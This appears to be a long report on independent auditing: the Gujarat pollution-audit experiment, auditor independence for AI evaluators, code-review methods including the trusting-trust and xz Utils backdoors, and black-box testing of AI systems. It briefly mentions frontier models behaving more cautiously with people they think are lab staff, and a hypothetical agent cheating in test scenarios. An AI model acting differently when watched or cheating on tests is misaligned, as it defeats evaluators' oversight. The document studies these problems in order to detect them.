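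The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, asks companies to embed evaluators from several organisations, let them report where they disagree, give them a direct line to the board and make sure they stay funded after an unwelcome finding. Using several organisations seems the best answer to Chiodo, because a team that had become attached to the company would have to explain why it missed a fault that another team found. This would help less if all the teams had become equally attached.

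### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on how auditors respond to incentives comes from a study of factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution control board. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. Auditors had to be recertified every two years and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

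Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on an experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly placed about half the plants in a new system and left the rest in the old one. Each plant in the new system got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter received 35,000.

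Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges check a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors in the old system had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, and that 73% were in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found that 59% were over the limit.

The table covers all the pollutants, using rounded figures calculated from the study's regression estimates.

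| | Auditors' readings within the limit | Back-check readings within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the drop can't be due to better firms joining the new system.

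Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings spread) lower than that of plants in the old system. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the overall difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

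The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the plants that cut their pollution were the dirtiest ones and mostly stayed over the limit. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the board threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times over.

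In the inequality, random assignment brought q close to zero, back-checks raised p, and better pay probably raised L, because an auditor expelled from the scheme had more to lose. The researchers introduced these changes as a package, so they could not measure their separate effects. However, reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced a benefit of $7,300. They also warn that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

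### What carries over to software

Duflo and colleagues believe that all third-party audit markets have this problem, and in every such market they knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Companies also hire their own auditors for SOC 2. Back-checks might even work better for SOC 2 than for factories, because a second auditor could draw a new sample of changes from the software release log months later and see whether the approvals exist, whereas a factory's waste water would be gone by then.

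The colleges in Gujarat back-checked auditors by measuring the same pollutants at the same places with the same technology. AI models are harder to back-check. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that the same input can produce different outputs, depending on the version, the settings or chance. A back-checker would need the exact version the auditor tested, many repeats of each question and an agreed way to grade the answers. Surprise visits may not work either, because models may behave differently depending on who they think they are talking to. In August 2026, the non-profit lab Transluce reported that frontier models were somewhat more cautious with people they believed to be AI lab employees, though Krywko notes that the effects were small on average.

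Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year and more volunteers than the scheme needed, so assigning auditors at random was easy. Far fewer organisations could audit a frontier developer. Gujarat's auditors also reported to a board that could have a plant's electricity cut off, whereas a customer who reads a bad SOC 2 report can only choose another vendor.

### The Delve allegations

Very fast audits may be a warning sign in software, as prices below the cost of the work were in Gujarat. Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million, sold software that helps companies pass audits such as SOC 2, and promised results in days. In March 2026 an anonymous writer called deepdelver accused the company, in *Delve*, of producing fake evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions for firms that rubber-stamped the reports. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower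 a hacker*, 493 of the 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typing error.

Delve disputes the allegations. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the company attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the claims "falsified" and "AI-generated", Infinity Compliance reports. Reports against the same criteria do naturally share much of their wording, but a template would not excuse conclusions written before the auditor had tested anything, if that is what happened. The start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve and a class action followed, according to WeMoral, but neither event proves the allegations.

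If the allegations against Delve are true, using a go-between made the conflict of interest worse. Audit firms that got clients through Delve would have had good reason to please it, and Delve needed clean reports quickly to keep its promise. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

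### Changing who pays and who chooses

The simplest reform is to stop fees from depending on results. The AI Evaluator Forum wants embedded evaluators to refuse any payment or reward tied to their findings. This prevents a company from paying only for favourable findings, but an auditor on a flat fee still has a reason to please the company, because it wants to be hired again.

An evaluator can refuse the company's money, but then she needs donors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. Donors can also have ties to the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum belong to a network that is closely intertwined with the AI industry and grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. Even an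 evaluator who takes no money from the company depends on it for future access.

**Pooled funding.** Under the plan in Tech Policy Press, frontier developers would pay into a common fund. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial money. No single company could then cut off an evaluator who embarrassed it, although the companies could still do so together. The Gujarat experiment offers only limited support for this plan, because the researchers raised the money for the pool and the plants did not pay into it.

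**Assignment by a public body.** The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a September 2026 memo, comes closest to the Gujarat design. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit and oversee auditing firms and assign them to audits, with money from industry fees. This would address both the choice of auditor and the payment.

The memo makes the fees opt-in, which looks like the plan's weakest point. In Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, around 30% of the plants in the study still filed no report in a given year, and the researchers suspected that some of these were especially dirty. AI companies with something to hide could choose not to join. According to the memo, partisan influence on federal agencies is growing, and a government-run clearinghouse would be exposed to it too. The clearinghouse would also need something like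 back-checks, because a randomly assigned auditor can still do a lazy job.

Rotating auditors limits their familiarity with the client, and a new auditor may notice what the last one overlooked. But if the client picks the replacement, it can still choose a lenient one. Gujarat's old audit system barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and the reports were still badly wrong. Rotation also loses knowledge of complicated clients, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to them for longer than a year.

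AEF-1 is a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations of AI. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Under AEF-1, the company whose system is being tested may not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in the checklist. It covers whether staff on an evaluation currently work for the company or its direct competitors, but not whether they used to or are about to. He cites an assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, while the checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests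 over the previous 48 months.

He also points to Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify Goodfire because of it.

A few more questions would easily close most of these gaps. But even with a complete list of ties, readers would have to guess how much each one affected the result. Bak-Coleman describes a stricter rule for American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines. A panel member with a relevant tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. An AI evaluator with a relevant tie could likewise help design the tests and leave the conclusion to colleagues without ties.

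### The case against strict separation

The main argument against strict separation is that few people can audit AI systems. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the work takes a rare mix of technical and governance knowledge, and that the companies being audited often lure away people who have it. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Most people with that experience got it at an AI company.

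Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, spent seven years at OpenAI and left in October 2024. If a 48-month disclosure rule were a ban instead, he could not audit OpenAI until October 2028. His institute, AVERI, promotes outside audits but does not conduct them, and it has accepted donations from current and former non-executive staff of frontier companies. He describes them as people who "know where the bodies are buried". Banning all such ties would remove some conflicts of interest, but also much of the knowledge an auditor needs.

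Brundage proposes addressing the shortage with mixed teams, made up of people from, for example, an audit firm, a cybersecurity firm, a safety non-profit and a university. He also expects business customers, insurers and investors to demand audits. In one respect, it would be better for them to pay the auditor than for the developer to do so, because they could lose money if they rely on a report that wrongly finds no problems.

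Back-checks could also reduce the number of independent experts needed. In Gujarat the colleges repeated only a fifth of the readings, and they never competed with the auditors for the same plants. If a company's chosen evaluators did most of the testing, a university group with no ties to the company could repeat a random fifth of it. The evaluators would not know in advance which fifth.

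## Checking the code

In a typical outside code review, a company gives a security firm its source code for a few weeks and gets back a list of flaws, each with a severity rating. Open-source projects publish their code, so anyone can review it. Reviewers usually combine several methods, because each misses a different kind of fault.

### Threat models and reading by hand

A reviewer starts with a threat model, a written statement of what the software must protect, who might attack it and what those people can already do. For the hypothetical bank's old scoring program, in which programmers wrote every rule, the reviewer might write that applicants control everything they type into the form and that the bank trusts its administrators. Writing this down can expose a design flaw, such as a clerk being able to approve his own loan, before anyone reads the code.

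A threat model also defines what counts as a security flaw. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, recently published one. According to *Linus Does Not Want Your AI Vibes in security@kernel.org* (2026), it excludes bugs that only someone with full administrator rights can exploit. But a threat model can't reveal an attack that its writers assumed wouldn't happen. A reviewer who trusts the bank's administrators won't look for ways one of them could raise a friend's score.

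Next she reads the code. A human reader can compare a program with its purpose, so she could catch a rule that contradicts the bank's policy. But people also miss a lot. In *Less is More* (2022), about 150 developers reviewed code with two security flaws, and 53% found a weak cryptographic algorithm while 37% found a leak of sensitive data. Developers told to look for security problems were eight times as likely to find a flaw as those who weren't. Specialists would probably do better, but few people look for security problems in everyday development. *SeRe* (2026) cites a finding that only 1% of review comments on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, dealt with security.

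### Static analysis, fuzzing and proof

A static analyser is a program that examines code without running it. For example, it might trace the text a customer types into a web form and raise an alert if that text reaches a database command unchecked. It can cover far more code than a person has time to read, but it detects only the mistakes its rules describe.

*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) tested three widely used analysers on 20,000 snapshots of code from 1,116 open-source projects. Half contained a known vulnerability, and half were taken after a repair. The researchers counted alerts only in the files that the repair had changed. They calculated the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable snapshot had more alerts than a randomly chosen repaired one, counting ties as half. A perfect analyser would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. Every analyser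 version they tested scored between 0.495 and 0.526.

F1 is a common measure that combines the share of vulnerable cases an analyser flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The best F1 was 0.478. Flagging every snapshot in this sample would have scored 0.667, so a higher F1 can simply mean more alerts.

This is a harsh test because a repair often changes a few lines and leaves the causes of other alerts in place. Still, an alert was almost no evidence that a file contained the known flaw, and the absence of an alert was only weak evidence that it didn't. In 79% of cases, the analyser Semgrep logged parsing problems or timeouts while reporting a successful run. A reviewer should therefore check that the analyser processed the code before writing that static analysis found nothing.

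Fuzzing means running a program on masses of malformed input and watching for crashes. Developers can reproduce each crash by running the program again on the input that caused it. But fuzzing finds only faults that can be detected automatically, so it would miss a bug that made the bank's program wrongly take 40 points off a score without crashing.

Fuzzers also struggle to reach faults that occur only under unusual conditions. Suppose a program rejects any file that doesn't begin with a particular four-byte code. A random file has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing. At 10,000 tries a second, a random fuzzer would need five days on average to get past that check. Modern fuzzers do much better, because they keep any input that reaches new code and build on it. Even so, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a flaw that fuzzers missed for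 years and that took a web page with a table of more than 65,535 rows to trigger. The share of real flaws that fuzzing finds is unknown, because nobody knows how many remain.

A formal proof can cover every possible input. The reviewer states a property mathematically, and a proof checker confirms each step from the code to that property. For the bank's old program, the reviewer could prove that two applicants with the same finances always get the same score, whatever their addresses, which no number of test applications could establish.

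A proof covers only the properties somebody wrote down, and it relies on assumptions about everything beneath the code. In 2009, Australian researchers completed a proof that seL4, a small operating system kernel, meets its specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of code and the proof about 200,000. The original proof assumed that the compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, worked correctly.

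### From the source to the program that runs

Customers run the compiler's output, called a binary, which a reviewer of source code may never see. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the 1984 Turing Award lecture by Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explains how someone could exploit this gap. Thompson altered a compiler so that it added a secret way in whenever it compiled Unix's login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this change, so he also made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both alterations into every new copy of itself. He could then delete them from the source, and the clean source would still produce a compromised compiler, which would produce a compromised login program.

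*Trusting Trust*, by thaliaarchi, reports that Thompson has confirmed carrying out this attack inside his own organisation. A mistake in the backdoor made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself, and someone there noticed. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's moral that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself.

Reproducible builds let outsiders check that a binary matches its source code. Developers remove whatever makes two compilations of the same source differ, such as timestamps and file paths. Anyone who then compiles that source with the same tools should get an identical binary. People compare copies by calculating a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. If a university and a rival company each build the program and get the same hash as the maker's download, the maker has almost certainly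 not added anything to the binary that isn't in the source.

Matching hashes are good evidence that a program was built from its published source, but they don't prove it. If everyone used Thompson's compiler, all the copies would match and all would contain the backdoor. David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, worked out a countermeasure called diverse double-compiling. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final output should be identical to the suspect compiler. To defeat this check, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in both compilers. Even a perfect match doesn't show that the source is harmless or that anyone has read it.

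Much of that source code was written by people outside the company being audited. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) cites an estimate that 90% of modern applications contain open-source components. These components have dependencies of their own, so an auditing firm hired for a few weeks can hardly read all the code.

### The xz Utils backdoor

xz Utils is a free set of tools for compressing data. Nearly 30,000 software packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two popular versions of Linux, used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). In 2021 its lead maintainer was Lasse Collin.

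Late that year, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending the project small, useful patches. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) describes what followed. From early 2022, Collin came under sustained pressure on the project's mailing list, and Jia Tan gradually gained control. In June 2023, a newcomer called Hans Jansen contributed a feature that the backdoor would later use. In January 2024, the project's website moved to a page that Jia Tan controlled. In all, Jia Tan wrote over 500 patches across several projects.

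The backdoor came out in version 5.6.0 in late February 2024, and again in 5.6.1 on 9 March. Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files, which people can't read. The instructions that unpacked it were only in the release archives, which Linux distributions download and compile. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) pointed out that someone who looked at the repository would have seen nothing wrong.

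The target was OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use xz itself, but Debian and several other distributions had modified it to work with systemd, which manages a Linux machine's services, and systemd's library depends on a library from xz. A reviewer could have read every line of OpenSSH's own code without seeing the backdoor. According to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), an attacker could use the backdoor to run code with full control of the machine.

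Andres Freund, a database developer, noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian were using a lot of processor time and that failed logins took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen odd errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes how he traced the delay. He first suspected Debian's own package, then found that the xz project's releases were compromised. The backdoor seemed to stay inactive when it detected certain debugging tools, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests. When it caused errors and crashes, the person who planted it released "fixes" and openly discussed them on mailing lists. Freund published his findings on 29 March, when the compromised versions had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux.

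Nobody found the backdoor by reading the code, despite the open-source saying that with enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow. Freund, who stressed that he was not a security researcher, found it because the program ran slowly, and he might have missed a more efficient backdoor. Openness did help once he was suspicious, because he could compare the release archive with the repository. But publishing code doesn't ensure that anyone reads it, and having more reviewers may not help much. *SeRe* cites an analysis of 3,126 open-source projects in which thorough reviews were associated with fewer vulnerabilities, while the number of reviewers made little difference.

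Reproducible builds alone would not have been enough, because everyone who compiled the tampered archive in the same way would have got the same hash. Someone would have had to rebuild the archive from the public repository and ask why the tampered one contained an extra line.

### AI systems as reviewers

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data transfer program with an estimated thirty billion installations. As of May 2025, he had seen no valid security reports made with AI help, according to his post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). By that December, AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities that curl was preparing to announce, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 13 December 2025.

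The best way to measure a detection rate is to plant flaws and count how many a reviewer finds. The American defence research agency DARPA did this in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, the competing systems found 86% of the planted flaws, up from 37% a year earlier, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*.

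Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser shows how much changed in the following months. Mozilla had tried AI audits with older models such as GPT-4, but false alarms made them impractical. It then built a system in which newer models write and run a test for each suspected flaw and discard those they can't reproduce. A scan with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148, according to the Mozilla statement in Schneier (2026), *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. An early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 more, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April 2026. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity. The bugs it has described include one that was 15 years old and another that was 20, in code that professionals had reviewed and fuzzed for years.

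**False alarms.** The error rate of these systems depends on which findings count as correct. Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026) lists 37,966 suspected vulnerabilities that its models had found in open-source software by 2 November. Security firms engaged by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of them, about a sixth, and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. The rate may not hold for the rest, because Anthropic gives priority to the most severe findings. The 94.2% figure also includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers decline to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

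Three days after that count, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The remaining report was wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. The scanner had found a real problem in 91% of cases but a security problem in only 11%, partly because curl had recently tightened its definition of a low-severity vulnerability.

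A good threat model should reduce such disagreements. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports few false alarms from scans that started from each project's own threat model.

**Cost and workload.** Having people check the results of an AI code scan can cost far more than the scan itself. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, checking them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much, not including the cost of any fixes.

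In open-source projects, volunteers do much of this work. The Linux kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day, according to a maintainer quoted by Willison (2026). Most were correct, but different people had begun reporting the same bug. By May, Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, was calling the list "almost entirely unmanageable" (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*). curl, which had already stopped paying rewards for reports, accepted none in July (Stenberg, 2026, *curl summer of bliss*). Since late October it has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public so that others can help. Stenberg accepts the risk that attackers will read those reports too.

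Fixes lag far behind reports. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to them by early November, or about one in eight. Some had asked the company to slow down, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The security firm Trail of Bits proposes fixes for some of the bugs in its AI-assisted reports. Its *Issues found* lists 2,036 reports and 466 accepted fixes, nearly one in four, with another 213 awaiting a decision. The two programmes cover different projects, so the comparison is rough, but a reviewer who supplies a fix saves the maintainer some work.

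Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that maintainers can now run the same models as outside researchers but lack the time to judge which findings are real. A stranger can't do that for them without first earning their trust. He is probably right about well-run projects. But customers of a company that sells closed software can't run a model on code they don't have, so they still need someone independent to check it.

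### One version on one date

A reviewer who had checked Firefox with Opus 4.6 and seen all 22 bugs fixed could honestly have reported that she knew of no others. Two releases later, a stronger model found 271. Her report would have accurately reflected what she could find with the methods she had at the time, but it would have been little evidence of how many flaws remained.

The code also changes during a review. curl's developers make about 11 changes a day, so a three-week review is more than 200 changes out of date when it ends. The reviewer may also have examined a different version from the one people use. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses security fixes that developers have added to a project's main code but not to its released versions. A reviewer who reads only the main code would find those flaws fixed, even though users of a released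 version still have them.

A useful report gives the hash of the exact version reviewed, the versions of its dependencies, the threat model, the tools and the dates. A customer can compare that hash with the hash of her installed copy. If they differ, the review did not cover the exact version she has. The report can also record attacks that failed. In Mozilla's logs, its AI models repeatedly tried to escape the browser's sandbox by a route that an earlier redesign had closed. Those failed attempts are better evidence for that defence than an empty list of flaws.

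## How researchers test behaviour from outside

A researcher who can't see a system's code or weights can still send it inputs, or collect outputs it has already produced, and look for patterns. She spends most of her effort designing a test whose result the company can't dismiss as a fluke or an unfair comparison.

### Ways of gathering evidence

In a paired test, the researcher sends the system pairs of inputs that are identical except for one trait. Suppose she wants to know whether a hiring tool favours men. She writes 1,000 CVs and makes two copies of each, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. She submits the copies in random order, far enough apart that the tool won't reject them as duplicates. Names also hint at age, class and ethnic background, so she uses many names for each sex.

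Suppose a researcher gives a screening tool 1,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. The tool treats both copies alike in 940 pairs, selects only the man in 45 and selects only the woman in 15. If the name made no difference, the 60 split decisions should fall about 30 each way, like coin tosses. The actual split is 3.9 standard errors from that, or 3.9 times the typical chance deviation. The researcher can therefore claim that changing the name changed some of the tool's decisions on these CVs.

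That gap is only three applicants in a hundred. If she had sent 1,000 CVs with men's names and a different 1,000 with women's names, and the tool had picked 400 of the first group and 370 of the second, the same gap would have been 1.4 standard errors. Pairing removes the differences between CVs that would otherwise obscure the effect of the name.

Researchers who study feeds and recommendations use simulated accounts, often called sock puppets. A researcher might open twenty accounts on a video site, set the age to 15 on half of them and 35 on the rest, and have a program play the same initial videos on all of them at the same times. She then records what the site recommends. Accounts with the same age will also get somewhat different recommendations, so she has to show that recommendations differ more between the age groups than within them.

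Simulated users are usually simpler than real ones. Britain's AI Security Institute studied how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI, and found that human questions were far more diverse than machine-generated ones. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine frontier models and found that details about a user, such as personality and past conversations, changed how readily the models went along with that user. Someone who tests only with new accounts could miss this, because those accounts have no history.

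Some outputs, such as search results and prices, are already public, so a researcher can collect them on a schedule and sort them by date or place, much as American Airlines' rivals did with SABRE's flight listings. The company can't object that the test was artificial, because the evidence comes from ordinary operation. But the researcher can't choose the inputs. If prices are higher in one district, she may be unable to tell whether the software based them on the district itself or on something that varies with it, such as delivery costs.

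Researchers need to ask a chatbot the same question many times, because it normally picks each word at random from several likely ones. A model that gives dangerous advice in one of every 500 answers, on average, has an 82% chance of giving none in 100 repeats of a question. To rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence, a researcher would need about 1,500 answers with no failures.

Repeating a few scenarios can't replace testing many different ones. Suppose a researcher runs 25 scenarios five times each, and an AI agent cheats in all five runs of one scenario and never in the others. It has cheated in 5 of 125 runs, or 4%. If she treats the runs as independent, she would estimate that the true rate is probably between about 1% and 9%. But she has seen only one bad scenario in 25, which is consistent with a true share of bad scenarios anywhere from 0.1% to 20%.

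### What a gap in selection rates shows

Often a researcher has only a record of what a tool did with real applicants. Suppose a hiring tool selects 40 of 100 applicants in one group and 30 of 100 in another. The impact ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one:

impact ratio = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

This is below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the researcher pools the groups, which gives an overall selection rate p of 70 in 200, or 0.35. The standard error of the difference is:

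√(p × (1 − p) × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.067

The difference of 0.10 is therefore about 1.5 standard errors. The table compares this with the same selection rates in groups of 1,000.

| | 100 applicants per group | 1,000 applicants per group |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 40 and 30 | 400 and 300 |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Difference in standard errors | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Chance of a gap this large if the true rates are equal | about 1 in 7 | about 3 in a million |
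| 95% interval for the true ratio | 0.51 to 1.10 | 0.66 to 0.85 |

With 100 applicants per group, the researcher can report a ratio of 0.75 among these 200 people and recommend a larger test, but she can't claim that the tool generally selects the second group less often. The data are also consistent with a true ratio of 0.6, so the company can't claim that the test cleared the tool.

With 1,000 applicants per group, she can claim that the tool selects the two groups at different rates among applicants like these. She still can't be 95% sure that the true ratio is below 0.8, because the interval extends to 0.85. If the ratio stayed at 0.75, she would need about 3,500 applicants per group to be that sure. A regulator might not care about sampling error. If the rule applies to the decisions the company made last year, and the data include all of them, the ratio was 0.75 and the tool missed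 the threshold.

As with the bank's districts, the ratio doesn't show whether the tool or a difference between the applicants caused the gap. A paired test can separate these explanations, though only for the CVs the researcher wrote. Together, the two methods let researchers measure the gap among real applicants and check whether the trait itself contributes to it.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

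Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Existing collections of test photographs were poorly suited to comparing groups. In Adience, for example, 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, and only 4.4% were women with darker skin.

The researchers collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for the high share of women in their parliaments and for their range of skin colours. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers inferred each person's sex from names, titles and appearance. They ran all the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++.

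The highest error rates were 0.8% for men with lighter skin and 34.7% for women with darker skin. Women with darker skin made up only 4.4% of the people in Adience, an older collection of photographs, so a 34.7% error rate for them adds just 1.5 percentage points to a product's overall error rate. In the new collection, where they made up 21.3%, it adds 7.4 points. A company could have tested its product honestly on Adience and barely noticed the problem.

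Gender Shades was not a paired test, so differences between parliaments' photographs could have caused some of the gap in error rates. Most people with darker skin in the collection were African, and most with lighter skin were European. The researchers checked for this effect by looking only at South Africa, whose parliament had members with darker and lighter skin, and error rates were again highest for women with darker skin.

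*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named.

| Company | Error for women with darker skin, first study | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, were still making about as many errors as the named companies had made before their updates. This suggests that being named in public pushed the companies to improve, though the researchers did not choose at random which companies to name. The named companies also knew which publicly available photographs the researchers had used, so some of the improvement may not have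 extended to other faces.

In June 2020, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its product, which it extended indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that inferred gender. The 2020 decisions came during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so they can't be attributed entirely to the audits.

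### Different users and later versions

Gender Shades gave each group a large share of the photographs so that researchers could compare the groups. To find the error rate among her own users, a customer has to weight each group's error rate by its share of those users. Outside researchers usually don't know these shares, which the company may have in its logs, so they can show that a product fails for some people much more easily than they can say how many. Diakopoulos points out that tests before release have to rely on expected use, whereas later audits can examine how the system actually behaved.

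A company can also change its system while a test is running. If a researcher submits all the men's CVs in March and all the women's in April, an update at the end of March could create a gap between the two groups' results or hide one. She should alternate between men's and women's CVs so that both are tested on the same version. She can also send a fixed set of questions every day. If the answers suddenly change, the system probably changed that day, even if the company announced nothing.

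### Checking which model answered

Many companies sell access to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The customer's program sends requests and receives text through an interface called an API. The customer pays for a named model but can't see which model answered. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a provider might intentionally or unintentionally substitute a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family or a retrained variant.

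A customer can test whether a provider is serving the advertised model if she can run a genuine copy herself. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one method. She puts the same question to her own copy many times, say 100, scores all the answers and sees where the provider's answer ranks among them. If both are the same model with the same settings, every rank is equally likely. Ranks that bunch together over many questions suggest a different model.

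A provider can make substitution harder to detect by using a cheaper model for only some requests. Honest providers can also cause false alarms, because they choose their own settings and rarely document them. These settings include the temperature (which controls how random the answers are), penalties for repetition, and standing instructions that the customer never sees.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed to tolerate such settings. The tester first measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. The surprisal of a token (a word or part of a word) is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with a 50% probability has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a 1% probability has a surprisal of 4.6. The score for the whole answer is:

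z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance expected for sₜ if the advertised model chose the token at that point. Answers that really come from the advertised model should score around zero.

Next she adjusts the temperature in her calculation until the batch's scores sum to roughly zero. This largely removes the effect of a provider's settings, which shift all the scores together. A substituted model produces individual answers that remain surprising at any temperature, so she counts the answers that still score above 3. If the scores were normally distributed, she would expect only 0.27 of these in 200 genuine answers. In practice, she runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible honest configurations and sets the limit for this count so that at most 5% of honest batches exceed it under each configuration.

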